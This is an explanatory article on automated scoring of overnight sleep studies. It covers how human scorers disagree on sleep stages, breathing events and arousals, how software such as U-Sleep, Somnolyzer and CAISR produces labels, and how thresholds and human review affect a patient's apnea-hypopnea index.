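# Automated scoring of sleep studies: what clinicians cannot inspect, and the risk of accepting or overriding the result

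## What is a scored sleep study, and how far do human scorers agree?

Polysomnography (PSG) is an overnight recording of a sleeping person's brain waves, eye movements, muscle tone, breathing, blood oxygen, heart rhythm and leg movements. Doctors use it to diagnose sleep disorders, especially obstructive sleep apnea, in which the upper airway repeatedly narrows or closes during the night. Before they can make a diagnosis from the recording, someone has to score it, which means turning hours of wavy lines into labels and counts. A trained technologist needs up to two hours to score an eight-hour night, according to *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on how technologists respond to suggested labels. Software now does the same job in a small fraction of that time, and a clinician signs a report based on the result. Whether the clinician should trust the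 software's labels depends in part on what the labels are and how far trained scorers agree on them.

### From the sensors to the signed report

Consider a hypothetical patient, a man of fifty who snores and falls asleep at his desk. A technologist attaches electrodes to his scalp to record his brain waves (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), and others beside his eyes, on his chin and on both legs. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) writes the manual that sleep laboratories use for scoring and runs a test for scorers. The *General Instructions* for that test list much of the remaining equipment: a heart trace, a microphone for snoring, a pressure sensor and a thermal sensor for airflow at the nose and mouth, and belts around the chest and abdomen to measure breathing effort. Another sensor measures the oxygen in his blood. Patients are usually recorded for only one night, although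 people tend to sleep worse on their first night with electrodes. Leger, Mutti and colleagues discuss this problem in their 2025 review, *Polysomnography in Transition*.

The technologist then works through the recording in 30-second stretches called epochs. They assign each epoch a sleep stage and mark breathing events, limb movements and arousals. The sequence of stages makes up the hypnogram, a chart of the night's sleep, and the marked events are reported as rates per hour.

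The physician interprets the study by reviewing the raw signals, reading the scored results alongside the patient's symptoms, and writing down what the study shows. Diagnosis is a further step. The physician who signs the interpretation is therefore usually relying on labels that somebody else made, as was already the case before scoring software was introduced. The signed result can lead to years of treatment with continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), the usual treatment for sleep apnea, which uses a bedside pump and mask to hold the airway open. If our patient drove a truck for a living, the result could also affect the decision on whether he is fit to drive.

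### The labels

There are five stages. Wake (W) typically shows a regular alpha rhythm of about 8 to 13 cycles per second when the eyes are closed. N1 is the transition into sleep, when the alpha rhythm breaks up and no very distinctive pattern replaces it. N2 is recognizable by sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster waves, and K-complexes, which are single large waves. N3 is deep sleep, with tall, slow waves (above 75 microvolts) over at least a fifth of the epoch. R, or REM sleep, combines rapid eye movements with low, mixed-frequency brain waves and slack muscles.

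Some of the borders between sleep stages are conventions. Until 2007, deep sleep had two stages, divided at the point where slow waves filled half the epoch. The AASM merged them to simplify scoring, but Leger and colleagues think the merger hides real differences. An epoch also gets a single label even if the sleeper changes stage during it.

An apnea is a drop in airflow of at least 90 percent that lasts ten seconds or longer. A hypopnea is a shallower drop, at least 30 percent for at least ten seconds, that also meets a second criterion, which has two versions in use. *Robust performances of a nocturnal long-term ECG algorithm* requires either a fall in oxygen saturation of at least 3 percent or an arousal. *Difference in spectral power density of sleep EEG* requires a fall of at least 4 percent, regardless of arousals. The AASM supported counting arousals in a 2018 position statement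 by Malhotra, Kirsch and colleagues, *Polysomnography for Obstructive Sleep Apnea Should Include Arousal-Based Scoring*.

An arousal is a brief shift in brain activity that interrupts sleep. The AASM defines it as an abrupt change in EEG frequency, lasting at least three seconds, toward theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha waves or frequencies above 16 cycles per second (Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues, 2026, *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers*). At least ten seconds of stable sleep must come before it, and in REM sleep the chin muscle must also tense.

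The labels depend on one another. A breathing event counts only if it starts during sleep, so sleep staging affects the breathing score. Under the 3 percent rule, whether a borderline hypopnea counts may depend on a three-second change in the EEG.

### The apnea-hypopnea index

The main measure of sleep apnea is the apnea-hypopnea index (AHI):

AHI = (number of apneas + number of hypopneas) ÷ hours of sleep

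An AHI below 5 means no sleep apnea, 5 to below 15 is mild, 15 to below 30 is moderate, and 30 or more is severe. *Cardiorespiratory Polygraphy for Detection of Obstructive Sleep Apnea* gives 15 as the level at which CPAP is the indicated treatment and qualifies for reimbursement in many countries.

Suppose the technologist marks 96 events and our patient slept for 6.5 hours, or 780 epochs. His AHI is 96 ÷ 6.5 = 14.8, which is mild. If the technologist also marked three faint hypopneas, the total would be 99 and his AHI would be 15.2, which is moderate.

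A scorer can also change the diagnosis without altering any breathing event, by changing how many minutes count as sleep in the denominator. If the scorer keeps the 96 events but relabels twelve event-free minutes as wake, the patient has slept 6.3 hours, and 96 ÷ 6.3 is again 15.2. Six minutes would have been enough, since 96 ÷ 6.4 is exactly 15. If two of the events had fallen within the twelve minutes, they would no longer count, and the result would be 94 ÷ 6.3 = 14.9, which is in the mild range.

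The choice of hypopnea rule can matter more than either. If 20 of the 96 events were hypopneas that qualified under the 3 percent rule without a 4 percent drop, the stricter rule would leave 76 events and an AHI of 11.7, even if nobody had misread anything.

### Measuring agreement

The plainest measure is percentage agreement, the share of epochs to which two scorers give the same label. It flatters them when one label is much commoner than the others. Say two scorers each call 90 percent of epochs sleep and 10 percent wake, and scatter the labels at random. They will still agree on 82 percent of epochs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

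κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the agreement observed and p_e is the agreement to expect from chance. If our two scorers actually agree on 91 percent of epochs, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. They have covered half the distance between luck and perfection. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By a common convention 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two scorers.

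Researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to measure how far scorers agree on a number such as the AHI. The ICC is close to 1 when the differences between scorers are small *compared with the differences between patients*.

### Agreement on sleep stages

*The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (2013) is the largest test by number of scorers. More than 2,500 scorers labeled 1,800 epochs from nine fragments of recordings, and on average they agreed with the majority's label 82.6 percent of the time. Agreement was lower for N3, at 67.4 percent, and N1, at 63.0 percent. Much of the disagreement occurred at transitions, such as the last epoch of wake before sleep onset or the first epoch of N2 after N1.

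Scoring fragments is a somewhat artificial test, though, and agreement on whole nights better reflects practice. In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023), ten experienced scorers from seven centers in Europe and Australia each scored the same 50 nights. Overall kappa was 0.71. All ten gave the same label to 48 percent of epochs, but they unanimously chose N1 in only 141 epochs, or 0.3 percent of the total.

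Averaged over the 50 nights, one scorer found about 20 minutes of N1 per night and another about 60. Deep sleep ranged from 53 to 127 minutes across scorers, so a patient could get a different idea of how he sleeps depending on who scored his study. Total sleep time varied less, from roughly 410 to 447 minutes, but it is the denominator of the AHI. With the same breathing events, the scorer who found the least sleep would report an AHI about 9 percent higher than the scorer who found the most.

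In *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) pooled 11 earlier studies and found an overall kappa of 0.76, but only 0.24 for stage N1. The best recent result is 0.93, which Choi, Ha and colleagues (2026) reported for three scorers and 30 patients in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*.

| Stage | Lee and colleagues, pooled studies | Nikkonen and colleagues, ten scorers | Choi and colleagues, three scorers |
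| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wake | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| N1 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| N2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| N3 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| REM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| All stages | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The pooled overall figure is higher than any pooled stage figure because different studies supplied them. Kappa depends on the patients and the mix of sleep stages, so small differences between columns mean little, but the gap between the last column and the others is too large to explain that way. Choi's three scorers each had at least ten years' experience and trained together on the manual just before the study, using recordings from a single hospital. One author works for HoneyNaps, a sleep-technology company. The result probably shows how much agreement a small team can reach once its members have aligned their scoring habits.

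Some of the disagreement between scorers is local custom, which training can change. In the Nikkonen data, the three pairs of scorers who shared a center had the three highest pairwise kappas (0.78 to 0.85), while the lowest was 0.58. Leger and colleagues describe a Taiwanese program in which 70 scorers took eight half-hour online lectures and then rescored the same test, and agreement rose from 74.6 to 82.3 percent.

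Some of the disagreement comes from the patient. Even in Choi's team, kappa for staging fell to 0.86 in severe sleep apnea, where constant interruptions break up sleep. *Personalized Scorer Modeling* (Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues, 2026) tabulates two public datasets with five scorers each. All five agreed on 59 percent of epochs in healthy volunteers and 57 percent in apnea patients, but for N3 they agreed on 57 percent in the volunteers and 35 percent in the patients.

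### Agreement on breathing events and arousals

The most detailed data on breathing events come from the same 50 nights and ten scorers. *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events* (Pitkänen, Pitkänen and colleagues, 2024) compared the scorings second by second. Raw agreement on whether an event was in progress was 94 percent, but kappa was only 0.32 because it counts only agreement beyond chance. Breathing events fill so little of the night that chance alone would produce about 91 percent agreement, so the scorers achieved only about 3 of the 9 possible percentage points above chance.

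Some of the second-by-second disagreement is between scorers who marked the same apnea but differed about when it ended. Mostly, though, the scorers disagreed about whether something was an event. At least one scorer marked an event at 5,307 places in the recordings, but five or more of the ten did so at only 40 percent of them. When scorers marked the same event, their start times typically differed by one second.

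Agreement also varied by type of event. Kappa was 0.21 for obstructive apneas and 0.12 for central apneas, in which the effort to breathe stops. It was 0.17 for hypopneas with only an oxygen drop and 0.09 for those with only an arousal. Rare events tend to get low kappas, so the exact values deserve some caution, but the lower agreement on hypopneas with only an arousal is unsurprising given how much scorers differ on arousals. Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues report that individual scorers marked from 2,737 to 8,679 arousals in the same recordings. Of the 15,304 places where any scorer marked an arousal, a third were marked by at least five scorers. The median ICC between two scorers' arousal indexes (arousals per hour) was 0.59, close to the 0.62 that *Feasibility and acceptance of self-applied home type-II PSG studies* reports for two scorers and 41 home recordings.

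Agreement on the AHI appears much higher. Its ICC was 0.93 among the ten scorers and 0.97 in the home recordings. In *Methods for home-based self-applied polysomnography*, where a second technician rescored 45 studies, the ICC was above 0.98 under either hypopnea rule. Some of the disagreement over single events cancels out when a scorer totals the night's events.

Yet the severity class was the same across all ten scorers for only 34 percent of the people in the 2024 study. Depending on the scorer, between 26 and 52 percent of them were classed as having no sleep apnea. The ICC can still be high because when patients range from almost no events to dozens per hour, a difference of one or two between scorers barely lowers the correlation. But that difference is enough to move someone across a cut-off. In this group, 22 percent of all AHI values were within one event per hour of a cut-off (5,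 15 or 30).

One dissenter among ten scorers is enough to break the agreement, and no clinic sends a recording to ten people, so the 34 percent figure is easy to overinterpret. Two scorers picked at random put the same person in the same class 76 percent of the time (54 to 88 percent, depending on the pair), so a patient seeking a second opinion on the same night's recording has roughly a one-in-four chance of getting a different class. The participants were volunteers with a median AHI of 7.2, many close to the lowest cut-off. A clinic with sicker patients might see fewer changes of class around that cut-off.

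However, the study probably understates how far unaided scorers differ. To imitate everyday practice, the researchers had all the scorers run the scoring program's automatic analysis first and then correct it. Scorers who correct the same automatic analysis are likely to agree more than scorers who each start from an unscored recording.

### No answer key

Sleep scoring has no equivalent of the biopsy that can sometimes settle a disagreement between radiologists. An epoch is N2 because a trained person judged it to be N2 by applying the manual's rules to the traces, and Leger and colleagues point out that the stages lie along a continuum. Researchers who need a reference usually take a majority vote, which is sensible but still based on opinions. Nikkonen and colleagues resolved tied votes using an order they describe as arbitrary. Hoseini and colleagues assume that no scorer is free from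 error, and weight each scorer's vote by how consistent that person is on each stage. The problem extends to software. *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* treats the agreement between experts as the upper limit for what a program can achieve.

Even so, not every label is a matter of taste. The rules require an apnea to last at least ten seconds, so an eight-second pause in breathing does not count. Yet all ten scorers in the 2024 study marked some events shorter than ten seconds, including a few that lasted less than a second and were plainly accidental. All ten scorers also agreed on the sleep stage for nearly half of all epochs. If software assigns a different stage to one of those epochs, the software is very likely wrong.

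When a clinician and the software score an epoch differently, she doesn't have ten other scorers' readings to consult, so she can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the software made a mistake, she did, or her colleagues would be evenly split. *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* reports a rescoring of 31 nights, 21 of them chosen because the software and the original scorer had agreed poorly. The new scorer, who had seen neither set of labels, had an average kappa of 0.54 with the original scorer and 0.58 with the software. If the software had simply been wrong, the new scorer should have agreed more with the original scorer.

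For the man with 96 events, then, the difference between a software AHI of 15.2 and a technologist's 14.8 is no evidence that either is wrong. If the software gave an AHI of 40, somebody would need to re-examine the traces.

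## How does software score a sleep study?

Scoring software receives our patient's night as a very large table of numbers. Li and Guan (2021), in *DeepSleep convolutional neural network allows accurate and fast detection of sleep arousal*, put the size at about 75 million values for eight hours of 13 signals, each sampled 200 times a second. The software reduces that table to 960 stage labels, a list of events and a few indices. It cleans the signals, cuts them into pieces, estimates how probable each label is for each piece, picks one, tidies up the result and counts the stages and events. Several of these steps depend on settings that somebody chose, and different settings can give the same patient a different AHI.

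### Preparing the signals

Cleaning the signals mostly means filtering out frequencies that carry little information about sleep. *Automated Analysis of the AASM Inter-Scorer Reliability Gold Standard Polysomnogram Dataset* (Tripathi, Nasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes CAISR, a research system that produces a complete sleep report. Besides the usual filtering, CAISR removes the 60 Hz interference from American mains electricity.

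Software also has to make signals from different laboratories comparable. Perslev, Darkner and colleagues (2021) present U-Sleep, a free sleep-staging program that can read recordings from almost any equipment. It resamples every signal to 128 values per second and rescales each channel so that the night's median is 0 and the middle half of the values spans one unit. It then clips values more than 20 units from the median, which usually come from a loose electrode or a patient turning over. Because rescaling removes the original voltages, U-Sleep cannot apply the manual's requirement that slow waves in deep sleep exceed 75 microvolts. It can only compare a wave's height with the rest of that patient's recording for the night.

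The software then divides the recording into short pieces. CAISR uses 30-second epochs for sleep stages and one-second pieces for everything else. Clinical reports still use 30-second epochs because the manual does, but the mathematics doesn't require that length. *U-Sleep* can produce up to 128 labels per second, and *Optimizing automated sleep stage scoring of 5-s mini-epochs* applies a later version of it to five-second pieces.

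### Hand-written rules and learned patterns

In older programs, an engineer chose which measurements the software would use, such as the amount of slow-wave activity in an epoch. These measurements are called features. *A Review of Methods for Sleep Arousal Detection Using Polysomnographic Signals* divides the work of these programs into preprocessing, feature extraction and classification.

Breathing events suit this approach because the manual defines them with numbers. The program in *Simple and Autonomous Sleep Signal Processing System* applies the manual's limits for airflow, duration and oxygen directly to the signals. If such a program misses an event, a reader can find out why. The airflow may have fallen by 28 percent, for example, instead of the required 30. Sleep stages are harder to define with numbers, since so much depends on what a K-complex looks like in a particular person.

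A deep neural network learns its own features, unlike a hand-coded program. It is a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, which a training program tunes until the output resembles the labels that human scorers gave to the same recordings. EnsoData, which sells the scoring program EnsoSleep, emphasizes this difference. According to its *AI Scoring FAQs*, hand-coded programs often take staff more time to correct than they save, while EnsoSleep learns from more than 2.8 million scored studies. This is a sales argument, but the problem it describes with hand-coded programs is plausible.

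Many systems mix the two approaches. Somnolyzer, a Philips product, began in 2005 as a program built on the older scoring manual. According to *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep for polysomnography* (Anderer, Ross and colleagues, 2023), a review written largely by Philips employees, the 2021 version feeds a neural network with features that engineers defined, including spindles, slow waves and eye blinks. CAISR uses neural networks for stages and arousals, signal-processing rules for breathing, and a detector based on the AASM's rules for limb movements. A clinician could therefore trace a hypopnea in its report to a rule, but not the sleep stage in which it occurred.

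### How U-Sleep stages a night

U-Sleep needs one EEG channel and one eye channel. It starts with an encoder made of twelve blocks. Each block slides a set of short filters along the signals, and each filter produces a new trace that rises wherever the signal resembles the filter's pattern. The block then keeps the larger of each pair of neighboring values, which halves the length of the trace. After twelve halvings, each remaining value covers 4,096 samples, or 32 seconds.

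A decoder, also of twelve blocks, reverses the process. It doubles the length at each step and adds back the finer detail that the encoder had at that scale, until there are five scores, one per stage, for every 128th of a second. A final part averages the scores over each epoch, recombines them and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(z_k) ÷ Σ_j e^(z_j)

where z_k is the score for stage k and the sum runs over all five stages. The probabilities always add up to 1.

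During training, the penalty for each epoch was −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the human scorer's label. If the scorer had written N2, the penalty was 0.89 when the network gave N2 a probability of 0.41, and 0.11 when it gave N2 a probability of 0.90. The training program repeatedly adjusted the network's roughly 3.1 million numbers to lower this penalty on recordings from 13 datasets, using the scorers' labels but no definition of a sleep spindle.

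U-Sleep takes seconds to stage a night on a laptop, and it uses different evidence than a technologist does. Each label can depend on the signal up to 6.75 minutes before and after the epoch. The network does not use the chin-muscle signal, although humans recognize REM sleep partly by slack muscles. Perslev and colleagues left that signal out partly because some recordings lacked it, and adding it to an earlier version had not helped. A physician who disputes a REM epoch because of the chin trace is therefore relying on a signal the network did not receive.

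A program's name doesn't fully identify it. *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* describes further training of U-Sleep on recordings from particular sites, which produces networks with the same design but different learned numbers.

### From probabilities to one label

Suppose that for one of our patient's epochs, shortly after he falls asleep, the software calculates probabilities of 0.46 for N1, 0.41 for N2, 0.11 for wake, 0.02 for REM and 0 for N3. The software picks the highest, so the hypnogram shows N1, just as it would if the probability of N1 were 0.99.

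The 0.46 may be an average. When a recording has several EEG and eye channels, U-Sleep stages the night once for every pair of one EEG and one eye channel, adds up the probabilities and takes the stage with the highest total. Suppose there are two pairs, and one gives N1 0.60 and N2 0.30 while the other gives N1 0.32 and N2 0.52. The averages are 0.46 and 0.41, so the label is N1, although one pair favored N2. *SLEEPYLAND* (Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues, 2025) extends the averaging to three networks of different designs and uses their disagreement to find epochs on which human scorers are also likely to disagree.

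Picking the stage with the highest probability is also only one possible rule. An epoch might have probabilities of 0.40 for wake, 0.35 for N1 and 0.25 for N2. Wake has the highest single probability, but the chance that the man is asleep is 0.60. Somnolyzer decides in steps. It labels an epoch wake only if the probability of wake exceeds 0.5. Otherwise, it compares REM with all non-REM sleep, then N3 with N1 and N2 together, and finally N2 with N1. It would label this epoch N1, while the simpler rule would label it wake. This adds half a minute to his sleep time, and so to the denominator of his AHI.

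After choosing the stages, Somnolyzer applies the manual's rules for continuing N2 or REM from one epoch to the next, which depend on where arousals, spindles and K-complexes fall. An epoch's final label can therefore differ from its most probable stage.

A hypnodensity plot shows the stage probabilities that a hypnogram leaves out. Anderer and colleagues credit the term to *Neural network analysis of sleep stages enables efficient diagnosis of narcolepsy* (Stephansen, Olesen and colleagues, 2018). Time runs from left to right, as in a hypnogram, but each epoch is a column divided into colors in proportion to the probabilities. Our patient's epoch would be a little under half N1 and two-fifths N2, with a narrow band of wake and a narrower one of REM.

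The same plot can show how human scorers split. In an example from Anderer and colleagues, 12 scorers labeled one epoch from a 76-year-old man with sleep apnea. Seven chose N2, four chose N1 and one chose wake, so the column is 0.58 N2, 0.33 N1 and 0.08 wake. Somnolyzer's designers trained it to predict this kind of split, using labels from two independent scorers and a third who settled on a consensus. Its 0.46 is best read as an estimate that 46 percent of scorers would choose N1. It can't be the probability that the epoch's true stage is N1, because no answer key exists to define the true stage.

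The choice between the two displays affects the totals. If our patient had 100 epochs like the one above, his hypnogram would show 50 minutes of N1 and no N2. Adding up the probabilities instead would give 23 minutes of N1, 20.5 of N2, 5.5 of wake and one of REM. For the 76-year-old, the majority-vote hypnogram contained 62 minutes of N1, while the twelve scorers averaged 78.3 minutes. Blurred epochs can also help with diagnosis. Stephansen and colleagues used mixtures of stages, such as wake overlapping with REM, to help identify narcolepsy.

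### Finding events, and where to set the threshold

An arousal can begin at any moment, so arousal detectors work on a much finer scale than the epoch. Li and Guan's network, DeepSleep, has the same encoder-decoder shape as U-Sleep, with 35 filtering layers. It takes in the whole night at once on 13 channels, compresses it to 256 points that each cover about 2.7 minutes, and expands it again. For every five milliseconds, it outputs a number between 0 and 1, where a high number means a probable arousal. Li and Guan found that the network did better when they gave it longer stretches of recording. That is a little surprising, because the manual defines an arousal by a few seconds of EEG and the sleep just before it.

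The events such a network finds depend on the events marked in its training data. Li and Guan trained DeepSleep on recordings released for a public competition in 2018. Pitkänen and colleagues point out that 99.6 percent of the competition's target arousals were respiratory effort-related arousals, which follow labored breathing and have their own scoring rules. This may explain why Li and Guan's version with only three muscle signals, two of them from the chest and abdomen, performed almost as well as their version with all 13 channels, even though an arousal is by definition a change in the EEG.

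The software then turns a curve of probabilities into a count of events. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, adapted DeepSleep for a study with eight professional scorers. Their program averages the output over three seconds to remove brief fluctuations and marks an event wherever the result exceeds a threshold. It merges events less than ten seconds apart and discards any longer than 60 seconds. The last steps follow *ALPEC* (2024), a method designed around the count of events because that is what clinics report.

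The threshold matters most. Suppose our patient had 100 true arousals in his 6.5 hours of sleep, though real scorers would not agree on the number. The figures below are invented, but their pattern is typical.

| Threshold | True arousals found | Missed | False | Total counted | Arousal index | F1 | F2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 70 | 10.8 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
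| 0.5 | 78 | 22 | 22 | 100 | 15.4 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 92 | 8 | 58 | 150 | 23.1 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 detects 32 more real arousals but also adds 48 false ones, and the index more than doubles. At 0.5 the index is exactly right even though the software makes 44 mistakes, because the misses and false alarms cancel out.

The last two columns are ways of choosing between thresholds. With TP for true events found, FN for misses and FP for false alarms,

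F_β = (1 + β²) × TP ÷ ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, and here it is highest at a threshold of 0.5. F2 weights a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, and it is highest at 0.3. Kraft and colleagues used F2, reasoning that a clinician can delete a false arousal but may never notice a missing one. That makes sense as long as someone reviews the scoring and deletes the false arousals.

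An extra arousal can also change the breathing score, since under the 3 percent rule it may make a borderline hypopnea count. Two false arousals that each had this effect would raise our patient's total from 96 events to 98 and his AHI from 14.8 to 15.1, which is in the moderate range.

Other programs set this trade-off differently. The arousal detector that Pitkänen and colleagues built marks a second as arousal whenever that is the more probable of the two labels, a threshold of 0.5. But during training they gave arousals three times the weight of everything else, because arousals fill so little of the night, so part of the trade-off was set before the threshold was applied. Their clean-up rules also differ from Kraft's: they require three consecutive seconds of arousal and drop any arousal that follows another by less than ten seconds. An unbroken stretch of 70 seconds would count as one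 arousal under these rules but would not count under Kraft's.

Somnolyzer lets the user choose among sensitivity settings for arousals, apneas, hypopneas, slow waves, and spindles and K-complexes. Anderer and colleagues tested these settings on sleep studies from ten apnea patients, which eight experts had also scored. The default setting came close to the experts' average, and five settings, from strictest to most sensitive, reproduced the spread among the experts' scores. They conclude that scorers differ mainly in how much evidence they require before marking something. Ten patients are too few to establish that, but it fits the wide range of arousal counts in the ten-scorer study.

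Once the events are scored, each index is the number of events divided by the hours of sleep or recording, and the software may have supplied both numbers. When Pitkänen and colleagues tested their detector on the ten-scorer recordings, they divided its arousals by the sleep time from their own staging network, so a staging error would carry over into the arousal index. For home tests without an EEG, *Autonomic arousal detection and cardio-respiratory sleep staging* compares the traditional method, which divides by recording time, with one that estimates sleep time from heart and breathing signals and leaves out events during wakefulness. If our patient's recording had lasted 7.5 hours, his 96 events would come to 12.8 per hour of recording.

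### What reaches the reviewer

According to EnsoData, EnsoSleep works in the background, detecting a new study in the laboratory's existing software, scoring it and putting it back for a clinician to review. Laboratories with several sites can instead use the company's online platform, EnsoHub, to view, edit and report on studies. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of the Sleep Apnea-Hypopnea Syndrome*, an older review, describes a Somnolyzer service in which sleep centers uploaded recordings to a central server and received the scoring and a report from it.

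The reviewer can correct individual labels after scoring, and a laboratory can adjust the software's settings beforehand. EnsoSleep has adjustable settings for staging, breathing events, arousals, oxygen drops and leg movements. EnsoData gives the example of the sigh that often follows an arousal, which software may score as a breathing event and most technologists then delete. A laboratory can set a period after each arousal in which the software scores no events. This saves a lot of clicking, but two laboratories with the same product could get different AHIs from the same recording if their settings differ.

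EnsoData also says its algorithm gradually learns the technologists' scoring tendencies, so they do not have to keep making the same edits. If it works as described, a laboratory whose staff tend to miss faint hypopneas could end up with software that misses them too, and a drop in edits would then be poor evidence that the scoring had improved.

### With review, with flags, or with neither

How much of the night's recording a person looks at depends on how the laboratory uses the software. EnsoData describes an arrangement in which the software scores everything and a clinician reviews the result. Perslev and colleagues suggest the same for U-Sleep in clinics that have experts, who would check the network's scoring for errors instead of scoring from scratch.

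Software can also direct the scorer's attention to particular parts of the recording. A product guide from Sleep Review (2020) describes a version of Somnolyzer that marked its scoring green where confidence was high, yellow where there was some uncertainty and red where there was a lot. The scorer could move quickly through the green parts and concentrate on the rest, and the guide reports time savings of 50 to 85 percent. Another product in the guide offered a list of suggested edits. Li and Guan propose highlighting possible arousals that a human has missed, and show several detections counted as false alarms that, on a second look at the traces, were probably real arousals. Kraft and colleagues tested giving scorers the software's help either from the start or only after a first pass, which lets them form an opinion before seeing the software's.

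Flagging only the uncertain parts of a sleep study leaves the rest with little or no review, so it depends heavily on the software reporting low confidence where its scoring is wrong. Errors it makes with high confidence are not flagged.

Some developers would go further and leave out the reviewer. Anderer and colleagues suggest that expert review of automatic scoring might no longer be necessary, since several programs agree with human scorers about as well as humans agree with each other. Their argument relies on average agreement, and they have a product to sell. Perslev and colleagues make a narrower case for places without experienced scorers, including clinics in developing countries, where the alternative may be no scoring at all. But their network, U-Sleep, was developed using recordings only from Europe and North America, and a clinic without an expert would struggle to notice if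 it did worse on the clinic's own patients.

A threshold that suits one use can be wrong for another. With the threshold at 0.3, a technologist reviewing our patient's study would have to delete 58 false arousals, which is tedious but harmless. Without a reviewer, the same setting would make the arousal index in the patient's report 23.1 instead of 15.4.

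## How accurate is automated scoring, and where does it fail?

Penzel and Salanitro (2025) write in an editorial, *Emerging challenges in the transition from manual to automated sleep scoring*, that certified software now stages sleep as well as human scorers do. Recent tests mostly support this. The evidence is weaker for breathing events, which determine whether our patient has sleep apnea. Even if the software agrees well with human scorers on average across many patients, it may still have put him in the wrong severity class.

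### CAISR against a panel of experts

Tripathi and colleagues ran CAISR, the research system that produces a complete sleep report, on 200 epochs from each of 57 recordings in the AASM's test for scorers, or 11,400 epochs in all. A panel of five experts, some of whom helped develop the scoring rules, supplied the reference labels. The researchers also compared the panel's labels with those of three experienced technicians from a university sleep laboratory, and with the most common answer among the test's users, about 6,800 of whom had scored each epoch.

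The table gives percentage agreement with the panel, with kappa in parentheses. The last column, calculated from the panel's labels, shows the agreement a program would get by giving every epoch the most common label, which is N2 for sleep stages and "no event" for everything else.

| Task | CAISR | Three technicians | Users' most common answer | Same label for every epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
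| Sleep stages | 82.1% (0.70) | 75.6–88.8% (0.57–0.80) | 93.5% (0.88) | 61.4% (0) |
| Arousals | 87.8% (0.45) | 90.1–92.2% (0.43–0.54) | 97.5% (0.83) | 91.6% (0) |
| Breathing events | 83.2% (0.34) | 86.6–90.4% (0.31–0.49) | 96.1% (0.78) | 89.3% (0) |
| Limb movements | 94.9% (0.11) | 95.5–97.3% (0.12–0.57) | 99.0% (0.86) | 96.3% (0) |

A program that never marked a breathing event would agree with the panel more often than CAISR does, so the high percentages for events mean very little. By kappa, CAISR is in the middle of the technicians' range for sleep stages, near the bottom of it for arousals and breathing events, and just below it for limb movements. Neither CAISR nor any technician agrees with the panel nearly as well as the users' most common answer does, because a majority of thousands cancels out individual lapses.

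Tripathi and colleagues conclude that CAISR works at the level of an experienced technician. That seems fair for sleep stages. For limb movements, however, agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.11), and the technicians were easier to match than they should have been because they normally score leg movements by different rules.

### One scorer, a consensus or the training labels

How accurate the software appears can depend greatly on whose labels researchers compare it with. CAISR's agreement on sleep stages (kappa) was 0.54 with one of the three technicians and 0.72 with another, on the same epochs.

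Comparing software with a single scorer can also understate its accuracy. If a technologist matches her colleagues' consensus on 85 percent of epochs, software that reproduced the consensus perfectly would agree with her on only 85 percent. A reader who saw only that figure might think the software had scored the other 15 percent wrong.

Dei Rossi and colleagues measured this effect with SOMNUS, their combination of three network designs. They tested it on 80 recordings from outside its training data, each scored by five people. SOMNUS agreed with the scorers' consensus more closely than any of the five did. In the 55 patients with sleep apnea, its average kappa was between 0.73 and 0.80 with the individual scorers but 0.85 with their consensus, compared with about 0.81 for the best scorer. In the 25 healthy volunteers, SOMNUS reached 0.89 with the consensus and the best scorer 0.83. Dei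 Rossi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, up to 27,494 recordings from many sources, in which the habits of individual scorers tend to average out. The result is better than CAISR's, but the two programs were tested on different recordings and against different panels, so it doesn't establish that SOMNUS is the better program.

The arousal detector that Pitkänen and colleagues built has results for all three kinds of reference. They trained it on 1,847 recordings from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), an American study. AJMC's *Deep Learning Model Matches Expert Agreement in Sleep Arousal Scoring* (2026), a news report on the work, gives these F1 scores:

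| Reference labels | Detector's F1 | Human scorers' F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 205 other MESA recordings | 0.77 | not given |
| Ten individual scorers, 50 new recordings (median) | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Majority of the same ten scorers | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Much of the fall from 0.77 to 0.61 on unfamiliar recordings probably reflects disagreement among the scorers, because the detector scored 0.74 against the majority on those same recordings. Most of its misses were also debatable, since 89 percent of the arousals it missed were ones that only a minority of scorers had marked. The detector agrees with scorers about as well as they agree with each other, though that agreement is not very good. For the arousal index, the median ICC was 0.66 between the detector and a scorer and 0.59 between two scorers.

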